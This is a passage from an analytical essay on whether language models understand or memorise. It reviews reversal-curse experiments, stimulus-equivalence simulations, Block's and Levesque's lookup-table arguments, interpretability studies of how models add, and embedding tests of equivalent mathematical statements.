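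A less direct remedy is to hide words in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. If the hidden word in "A is B" is A, the model must work back from B, although it never sees "B is A". In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models trained with two versions of this method correctly answered 86 and 45 percent of reversed questions about invented celebrities. When the researchers never hid A, accuracy fell to zero. They also compared the models' internal states for each fact and its reverse, and found no sign that the two were stored together, though their test could detect only simple connections. The models seem to have stored each direction separately.

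Jeon and colleagues found more sharing in masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words. In a simplified model with one layer, the support that B gives to A is

α × Y,

where Y is how strongly B suggests A, and α is how much attention the model pays to B. Only α depends on where B is in the sentence. Training on "[hidden] is B" increases Y, which also helps with "B is [hidden]". This explains how practice in one word order can carry over to another, but the model still has to practise predicting A from B.

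Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, came closer to genuine derivation. They made up 100 married couples and fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on three statements about each:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

Only the first statement says who is married to whom, and none of them leads from Bob to Alice. Yet when asked for Bob's wife, the model was right about half the time. A model that had learned only the name of each woman's husband scored close to zero.

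To answer correctly, the model apparently has to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as the same person, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model derived it. But results vary widely with the setup. Accuracy was almost 100 percent when the names were single tokens and 10 percent when they were three tokens long, and adjusting one training setting moved it between 12 and 55 percent. Early in training, the model usually answered that Bob's wife was Bob, because it had learned to copy the name after "wife of".

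### Equality between new symbols

*Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) tests all three properties of equality. It also tests "less than" and "is a proper subset of", which are transitive but not symmetric. The researchers added new symbols to two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and trained only the numbers that represent those symbols. "Out-of-context" means that the facts a model needs are not in the prompt.

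The models answered yes or no to questions such as whether one symbol equals another. In the minimum setting, they learned just enough facts to derive the rest. In a second setting, they also saw examples of properties other than the one under test. The researchers compared the scores with random guessing, which scores 50 percent, and with a baseline that answers yes as often as "yes" was correct in training. The table gives Llama's results in percent, with transitivity tested over two steps.

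| Property | Minimum training | Baseline for minimum training | With extra examples | Facts in the prompt, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality: reflexivity | 86 | 89 | 98 | 90 |
| Equality: symmetry | 75 | 50 | 62–72 | 81 |
| Equality: transitivity | 62 | 50 | 57 | 60 |
| Less than: nothing is less than itself | 9 | 0 | 58 | 55 |
| Less than: the reverse is false | 1 | 0 | 12–97 | 48 |
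| Less than: transitivity | 97 | 100 | 61 | 39 |

The 97 percent score for transitivity is no evidence that the model understood transitivity. Every "less than" fact in the minimum training was true, and the model had learned to say yes to nearly everything, so it was wrong on almost every question where the right answer was no.

With the facts in the prompt, Llama did slightly better on the symmetry of equality than it did after training, but worse than guessing on the transitivity of "less than". Mistral scored only 52 percent on symmetry. Writing out their reasoning might have helped, but neither model did so.

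Llama's 75 percent for symmetry is the main positive result. Shaki and colleagues conclude that small models can avoid the reversal curse, which they attribute to the ambiguity of the word "is". However, their questions contain both symbols, so the model never has to produce a missing name, as GPT-3 failed to do.

The model may also have learned only that two symbols belong together. It would then accept the reverse of any statement it had learned, which is right for equality and wrong for "less than". Llama's results partly fit this explanation. With extra examples, it correctly rejected reversed "less than" statements only 12 percent of the time for neighbouring symbols, but 97 percent of the time for symbols at opposite ends of the order. So it had learned something about the order, but not that "less than" can never be reversed.

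The symmetry result is also unstable. Llama's score fell from 75 to 47 percent when the researchers averaged the symbols' representations from ten training runs. The baselines suggest that equalities and inequalities count equally toward the score, though the minimum training included only one inequality. If so, half of the score depends on a single reversed pair.

### Stimulus equivalence and learning by elimination

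Psychologists have long run similar tests on people. After learning a few pairings between unrelated items, people often treat all the items in a group as interchangeable, which is called stimulus equivalence. Carrillo, Yazidi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations*, tested three kinds of neural network for this: a simple feedforward network and two small transformers, one like BERT and one like GPT. They also built a comparison agent that could learn only associations.

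There were 24 items in four classes, from A1 to F1 through to A4 to F4. Each trial showed a sample and three options, one of which belonged to the same class as the sample. The 18 conditions combined three choices:

- The taught pairs formed a chain (A–B, B–C and so on), or A was always the sample, or A was always the right answer.
- Training showed which items match and which don't, only which match, or only which don't.
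- The wrong options came from a narrow or a broad set. If B1 was the right answer, the narrow set was B2, B3 and B4, while the broad set was all 18 items in the other classes.

With four learners, this made 72 runs. The associative agent stores a number for every combination of sample and option. Each number starts at about 0.5 and becomes 1 if training rewards that choice or 0 if it doesn't. In the test, the agent picks the option with the highest number. It cannot reverse a pair or join two pairs.

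The agent can still pass a symmetry test by elimination. Suppose it has learned the chain with the broad set of wrong options, and the test shows B1 with the options A1, A2 and A3. The agent has never learned that B1 goes with A1, so its number for that pair is still about 0.5. But A2 and A3 were wrong options for B1 during training, so their numbers are 0, and the agent correctly picks A1. With the narrow set, B1's wrong options were only C2, C3 and C4, so the agent would have to guess.

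The table gives the highest scores, all from conditions with the broad set.

| Learner | Training | Reflexivity (%) | Symmetry (%) | Transitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Chain | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Feedforward network | Chain | 89 | 87 | 87 |
| GPT | Chain | 72 | 96 | 84 |
| Associative agent | Chain | 88 | 95 | 86 |
| Associative agent | Chain, only what doesn't match | 85 | 88 | 85 |
| Feedforward network | A always the answer | 84 | 34 | 93 |
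| Associative agent | A always the answer | 93 | 23 | 100 |

The associative agent did about as well as the networks on the chain, and it scored at least 85 percent on every test even when training never showed it a correct match. When A was always the answer, it got every transitivity question right and most symmetry questions wrong, which a learner that had formed equivalence classes would not do. It failed the symmetry questions because A had never been a sample, so it had nothing to eliminate.

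On the chain, only the F items were never samples, so elimination should solve every question whose sample is not an F item, and the agent guesses among three options on the rest. This predicts scores of about 89, 87 and 87 percent, which are exactly the feedforward network's scores.

Only six of the 72 runs reached 90 percent on any test. All six used the broad set of wrong options, and three were of the associative agent.

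As a control, Carrillo and colleagues taught only the matches. They replaced the wrong options in training with dummy items that never appeared in the test, so learners could not answer by elimination. No learner then reached 70 percent on any test. On the chain with the narrow set, every score was below 36 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing.

This strongly suggests that the high scores depended on learning which items don't match. It is weaker evidence that the networks can't form classes from matches alone, because the right answer in these training trials was always the only item that wasn't a dummy. A network could succeed by avoiding dummies, without learning which items go together.

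The associative agent doesn't explain all the results. BERT did better on the chain than elimination predicts. GPT scored 82 percent on symmetry when A was always the answer and the wrong options came from the narrow set, where elimination doesn't help. However, it scored 4 percent on both reflexivity and transitivity, so it hadn't formed equivalence classes either. The researchers ran each condition only once, so some of these differences may be luck. The networks were also small and trained only on this task, so their scores are weak evidence about large language models.

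Large models can still reach untaught answers by association. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on a network of related facts about invented categories, and it got some reversals right more often than chance. They point out that it could have used other facts to get those answers. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles, and that eagles have wings, may connect eagles with birds without reversing anything. A model that has seen "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might also produce "All X include Z" because the words go together. The same association gives a wrong answer if "all" is replaced with "some".

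Withholding a pair prevents a model from recalling it, but the model can still answer correctly by association. To measure how much of the score association could produce, a tester needs a purely associative baseline that learns from the same material and chooses from the same options. The model's score is evidence of derivation only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline's.

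## What goes on inside the model, and whether a lookup table could understand

If understanding consists only of giving the right answers, a complete table of sums understands those sums as well as anything can. If understanding also depends on how a system produces its answers, finding out whether the system understands requires looking inside it.

### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the best-known argument that whether a machine is intelligent depends on its inner workings. Block argues against the idea behind the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed replies from a person's. He refines that idea into the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody types, then describes a machine that has this capacity but isn't intelligent.

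Suppose the test lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers records every one in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and repeats the process until the hour is up.

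This machine always has a sensible reply, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant, but they are not evidence that he is good at chess.

Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but process information quite differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that producing sensible replies by retrieving them from storage doesn't count as intelligence. He suggests that such a machine lacks a certain richness of processing, though he admits that he can't say exactly what that is.

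### Whether the size of the table matters

Block's argument only needs this machine to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it. He estimates that an hour's conversation might take 100 sentences, each chosen from about 10^15 meaningful ones, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. He argues that if "intelligent" just meant "able to reply sensibly", an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, and it isn't one.

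One could amend the definition to exclude any system whose storage or search grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that doing so concedes his argument, because the amended definition includes a condition on what happens inside the system.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque uses addition to show how large a lookup table would have to be. He imagines a person in a room who can't add and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book in the room gives the total for every possible list. Looking up totals in this book isn't adding, but the book would need 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. A partial book would almost never contain the list that the person received.

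A second book, the size of a pamphlet, contains a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque says that a person who memorises this book has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. He concludes that nobody could produce the right totals without adding, so behaviour is what matters.

He accepts that his argument works only when there are too many possible questions to store. He says that a person who had memorised the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers would still not know how to add. So he and Block agree about what a lookup table lacks, but disagree about whether one could pass a demanding test. For a consistency test on numbers below 100, the kind of table Block worries about could actually be built, since it would need only 10,000 entries.

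Levesque also assumes that the answers are always right. He argues that once a table is too big, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart and combine the pieces, which is addition. But a system that is right most of the time might use a collection of rough rules, none of which amounts to adding.

### Whether behaviour is the only evidence

Other philosophers deny that inner processes matter in themselves. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved like a speaker would know the language as much as any human speaker, however different its mechanism. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

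One argument for judging machines by their behaviour is that we judge one another that way. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, replies that we don't rely on behaviour alone even with people. When a child passes a psychological test, we already know that children's brains closely resemble adults' brains, so we can reasonably suppose that similar behaviour has a similar cause. We have some of this background knowledge about crows too, but almost none about language models. Language models have also been trained on a large part of the internet, which makes mimicry a more serious possibility.

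His example is Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Hans was responding to unintentional cues from his handler and the crowd. Giving him more sums in front of the same people would have produced more right answers without revealing how he got them.

Researchers can record and alter everything that happens inside a language model, but they still need to decide what to look for.

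### Representations that match

One proposal is to look for a shared internal code. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) treat a system as capable of understanding if it represents expressions in a way that preserves relations such as equivalence. By comparing the representations of two expressions, the system must be able to tell exactly when the expressions have the same value:

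δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) is true if and only if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧

Here e and e′ are expressions, κ is the surrounding text, and ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in that text. The procedure μ builds a representation of each expression separately, and δ compares two representations.

Merrill and colleagues wanted to know whether a system could learn such representations from text alone. Text contains some clues, because programmers often write tests such as "assert x == 3" to check that x equals 3, and most of what they assert is true. To find the most a system could learn from such clues, the researchers gave μ access to an equality oracle, an imaginary source that correctly answers whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The comparison step, δ, can't consult the oracle.

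Suppose first that an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in ordinary arithmetic. Then a very simple procedure works:

1. List every possible string of symbols in a fixed order, with the shortest first.
2. Go down the list, asking the oracle whether each string is equal to the expression.
3. Stop at the first one that is, and return its position in the list.

If the only symbols are the ten digits and a plus sign, the list starts with the empty string at position 0, then the 11 single symbols, then the pairs. For 47 + 38, the procedure takes 106 questions to reach "85" at position 105, and it returns 105. For 38 + 47, it takes another 106 questions and returns the same number. The procedure meets the definition because equivalent expressions always get the same number and expressions with different values always get different numbers. It always stops because, at worst,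 it reaches the expression itself.

Yet no step of the procedure adds anything. It searches through equalities that the oracle already has. The adding happened elsewhere, as it did in the imaginary world of *Artificial Addition*, where pocket calculators store a giant table of arithmetical facts that people entered by hand. The procedure doesn't use commutativity either, since it starts a new search when the numbers are swapped.

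(This is a fair objection to the definition as an account of understanding, but it doesn't affect the proof. The proof only had to show that enough information about equality makes matching representations possible.)

### When meaning depends on context

The procedure fails if an expression's value can change. In a program, x + 6 is 8 after "x = 2" and 9 after "x = 3", so no single position in the list can stand for it everywhere. Merrill and colleagues prove that for some languages of this kind, no procedure can build the required representations from a finite number of questions to the oracle.

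Their example is a family of programs that share a secret number, M. Each program also contains an ordinary number, n, and prints whether n is less than M. The task is to work out when the expression "n is less than M" is equivalent to "True".

If M is infinite, the two expressions are equivalent in every program. Suppose a system tests n = 1, 10 and 1,000, finds them equivalent each time, and builds its representations from those answers. If M were 1,001, it would have received the same answers and built the same representations. But at n = 1,001 the expressions are equivalent if M is infinite and not equivalent if M is 1,001, so the system must be wrong in one of the two languages. Testing more values of n doesn't solve this, because M could still be larger than every value tested.

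The difficulty resembles Kripke's quus, since no finite set of checks rules out a change beyond the cases checked. A person with only the oracle's answers could not identify M either, although a person might have other ways to find it. The proof also requires the system to be right in every context. If n has an upper limit, a system can quickly find M, or learn that it lies above the limit, by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim that the result carries over to natural language. The result also does not affect swapped sums, because 47 + 38 equals 85 in any context.

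### What models do when they add

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), is among the most detailed studies of how language models add. The researchers examined four open models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J) answering short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They didn't give the models any special training in arithmetic.

To find out which components mattered, the researchers ran a model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the component was probably involved in the arithmetic. The components they identified in Llama 3 8B accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer.

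They then examined individual neurons, the small units that become more or less active depending on the input. In the later layers, where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for the arithmetic. Many responded to recognisable patterns. One became active on subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it made every answer in that range slightly more likely. Others responded when one of the two numbers fell within a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but many neurons each make 158 slightly more likely, and fewer do so for other numbers.

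The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. They matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one kind of heuristic, but that figure depends partly on their method. They drew up the categories after looking at the neurons and required only a 60 percent overlap with the expected pattern. They also studied only prompts that the model answered correctly and whose numbers were small enough to be single tokens. Adding 20-digit numbers requires more than this, because the model has to handle each number in several pieces.

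Such a mechanism could easily be sensitive to order. A neuron that responds to the size of the total is equally active for 47 + 38 and 38 + 47, but one that responds only when the first number is between 40 and 50 is active only for 47 + 38. Partly different neurons would then contribute to the answer for each order, so a model might get one right and the other wrong. This might help explain the persistent failures on swapped sums that Yan and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B, although those sums were mostly far longer.

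Other researchers have found that models represent numbers partly through periodic functions, which repeat at regular intervals. A representation that repeats every ten, for instance, is the same for 7, 17 and 47, so it keeps only the last digit. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites several studies that found such representations in ordinary addition, including one by Kantamneni and Tegmark. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features contribute but consider them one part of a more complex mechanism.

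In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude adds numbers by combining small lookup features with estimates of the answer's size. If one part of a model has stored that numbers ending in 7 and 8 have a sum ending in 5, and another part estimates that 47 + 38 is in the eighties, the answer has to be 85. This method differs from the one schools teach, but it doesn't rely on recalling the whole sum.

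### From memorising to computing

The clearest case of a network that stopped using memorised answers comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2023 experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113. For example, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 − 113 = 13.

The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as we would expect if it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent. This improvement happened only when the training penalised large internal values, a penalty that favours compact solutions.

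By this point the network was using trigonometry. It represented each number as an angle on a circle, where a full turn was 113, and added numbers by combining the angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

It then scored each possible answer, giving the highest score to the one whose angle was closest to a + b. The sum wraps around without an extra step, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

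A single circle is too imprecise because neighbouring answers get almost the same score. The network therefore used five circles, with the numbers going round each at a different speed. The table shows how this helps with 55 + 71, using two illustrative speeds.

| Possible answer | Score when 113 steps make 1 turn | Score when 113 steps make 20 turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
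| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

On the slow circle, 14 scores nearly as well as 13, and on the fast circle 30 does. Only 13 scores well on both.

The network learned the trigonometric method more gradually than its accuracy suggests. By disabling different parts of the network at different stages of training, the researchers found that the method had developed while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums reached its full level only as training removed those answers.

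A consistency test would miss much of this. If the training examples include both orders of a sum, the network answers them consistently both before and after the change. The formula also gives the same result when a and b are swapped, so the finished method is consistent even on sums the network has never seen.

We should be careful about applying this to language models, because the network was tiny and learned only one task, which is unusually well suited to a method based on circles. But its training does show that one network can hold both memorised answers and a general method at the same time, so there may be no single answer to the question of which one a model uses.

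### When a small table becomes a method

The school method for addition also uses a table, so using stored answers can't be what distinguishes looking up a sum from working it out. Levesque considers larger tables to see whether size makes the difference. With a 100 × 100 table, a person could add two columns at a time, in effect working in base 100. With a table for every pair of ten-digit numbers, the person would be working in base 10 billion. Levesque holds that someone who uses either table repeatedly to total a long list is adding, but someone who uses the larger table once, to add two numbers, is only looking up the answer.

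He therefore judges the procedure by whether it extends to longer lists and longer numbers. Changing a stored entry shows the same difference, because a system resembles a method more when more of its answers depend on each stored item. In the complete table of 10,000 sums, changing one entry affects one sum. In a 10 × 10 table with carrying, changing the entry for 7 + 8 from 15 to 16 makes every sum with a 7 above an 8 in either column wrong, which is 199 of the 10,000.

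By this measure, Mohsenvand's table of 242 columns is part of a method, because each column appears in an unlimited number of sums. The heuristics in Llama 3 8B fall in between, because a neuron for answers from 150 to 180 helps with many problems but not with one whose answer is 4,000.

A person could use Levesque's pamphlet to add numbers of any length without ever learning that addition is commutative, because its 10 × 10 table, like Mohsenvand's, has separate entries for a + b and b + a.

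Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains in a post that, for any finite set of inputs, each neuron in a network can be described by a table listing its output for every input, and the network's output is built from a sum of these tables. This is true whether the network has learned a general rule or memorised everything, so it doesn't help to ask only whether the network "is" a lookup table. The useful question is whether a neuron also has a simpler description that covers many inputs, such as "answers between 150 and 180".

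Some tasks have no general rule to learn, so the answers have to be memorised. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team. The same researchers tried to explain how a model called Pythia 2.8B recalled the sports of 1,500 athletes. They narrowed the process down to about 50,000 neurons but couldn't fully explain how they worked. English plurals are a mixed case, since adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised.

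Another approach is to compare the program's length with that of a lookup table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* considers a program tested on 100 inputs that are each a billion digits long. A plain table of the inputs and outputs would take at least 200 billion bits, so a much shorter program that gives the same answers can't be storing them in that form. But a table can also be compressed, and it isn't clear how far we can compress it before we should stop calling it a table. The same uncertainty applies to the sorted table of sums, which uses commutativity to halve its storage.

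### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think we should distinguish degrees of understanding, given these findings. They start from a common philosophical view that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels.

| Level | What the model connects | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
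| State of the world | Facts about things, including facts that change | A network that tracks the board in the game Othello |
| Principled | Many facts, through a rule that generates them | The network that learned modular addition |

The conceptual level is the closest to what a consistency test is meant to detect. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to something in the input. One feature in Claude became active for the Golden Gate Bridge's name, for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions of the bridge in other languages, and for pictures of it. The feature also affected Claude's answers. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A lookup table has no shared feature that equivalent questions activate.

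In the Othello experiment, a network trained only on lists of moves learned to predict legal ones. Researchers could read the state of every square from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It also predicted legal moves in games from the quarter of possible games that they had withheld from its training, so it can't have been reciting memorised games.

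A sceptic can object that a system can contain information without understanding it. A climate simulation contains jet streams, in the sense that an expert could find them in its output, but nobody thinks it understands them. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the Othello network stores the board in a simple form and relies on it to choose moves. This is a good answer to the charge that researchers are merely reading patterns into the network, but it doesn't show that using a representation amounts to understanding. A person who accepts Block's demand for richness could still say that a board-tracking program isn't rich enough.

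Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the method that found the bridge feature can produce misleading features. The Othello result comes from a game with 64 squares and fixed rules, so it may not carry over to the world at large. Even in Othello, the network seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were enough.

Their case is weakest for the principled level in large models. As partial support, they cite Nikankin and colleagues among the studies suggesting that language models add by combining several periodic representations. But that paper concludes that the models have no robust algorithm for arithmetic. If so, the best example of principled understanding comes from a network built for a single task, while language models do ordinary sums with a mix of rough rules and partial methods.

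Beckmann and Queloz can accept much of this, since they expect simple and sophisticated mechanisms to coexist in one model. They also distinguish applying a rule learned in training from finding a new rule for a new kind of problem, and the modular addition network is evidence only of applying a learned rule. Their levels of understanding are most useful for saying what a given piece of evidence supports. For example, a model might connect many descriptions of the same bridge but have no rule connecting a + b with b + a.

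### Equivalent statements in embedding models

If equivalent expressions shared an internal representation, we might expect their embeddings to be close together. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (Ye, Rao and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on 270 pairs of mathematical statements. Each pair expressed the same idea in the language of two different fields, such as geometry and algebra. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs, the researchers edited them to look less alike, and GPT-5.5 checked that they were still equivalent.

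The researchers then embedded all 540 statements and counted how often a statement's equivalent was the nearest of the other 539.

| Embedding model | Equivalent is nearest (%) | Among the nearest five (%) | Among the nearest 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 17.0 | 47.8 | 78.1 |
| The same, after extra training | 27.2 | 63.1 | 89.8 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 25.0 | 62.8 | 88.9 |
| The same, after extra training | 28.9 | 63.7 | 89.8 |

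Statements mostly clustered by field. A statement about vector spaces tended to be closer to other statements about vector spaces than to its equivalent in module theory, a more general branch of algebra. These models fail badly by the standard of Merrill and colleagues, which requires representations that reveal equivalence without error.

The embeddings still capture a good deal about equivalence, even though the researchers had removed easy clues from the wording. With Octen, the equivalent is nearest 25.0 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent if the order were random, and among the nearest 20 in 88.9 percent of cases, compared with 3.7 percent. Octen's embeddings seem to reflect both terminology and mathematical content, with terminology usually having the stronger effect.

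Some of the pairs may also be less equivalent than the test assumes. One consists of the identity map on a set, which sends every element to itself, and the definition of an identity arrow in category theory. The second definition is more general. The two coincide only when the objects are sets and the arrows are functions, so an embedding that places them some distance apart isn't obviously wrong.

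The extra training used about 118,000 mathematical statements, each written both in ordinary language and in the formal language of the proof checker Lean. Ye and colleagues rewarded a model for placing the versions of one statement close together. Qwen improved by 10 points on the 270 pairs, and Octen by only 4. These pairs were all in ordinary language, so Qwen had learned something beyond matching prose to Lean code. Both models became worse at finding duplicate questions on a website for mathematicians, perhaps because their training had been too specialised.

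Embedding models compress a whole statement into one list of numbers for quick searching. A model that can reason about two statements before answering may recognise an equivalence that its embeddings obscure. The result matters more directly for the search for contamination, because Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to find duplicates and could easily have missed a problem restated in the terms of another field.
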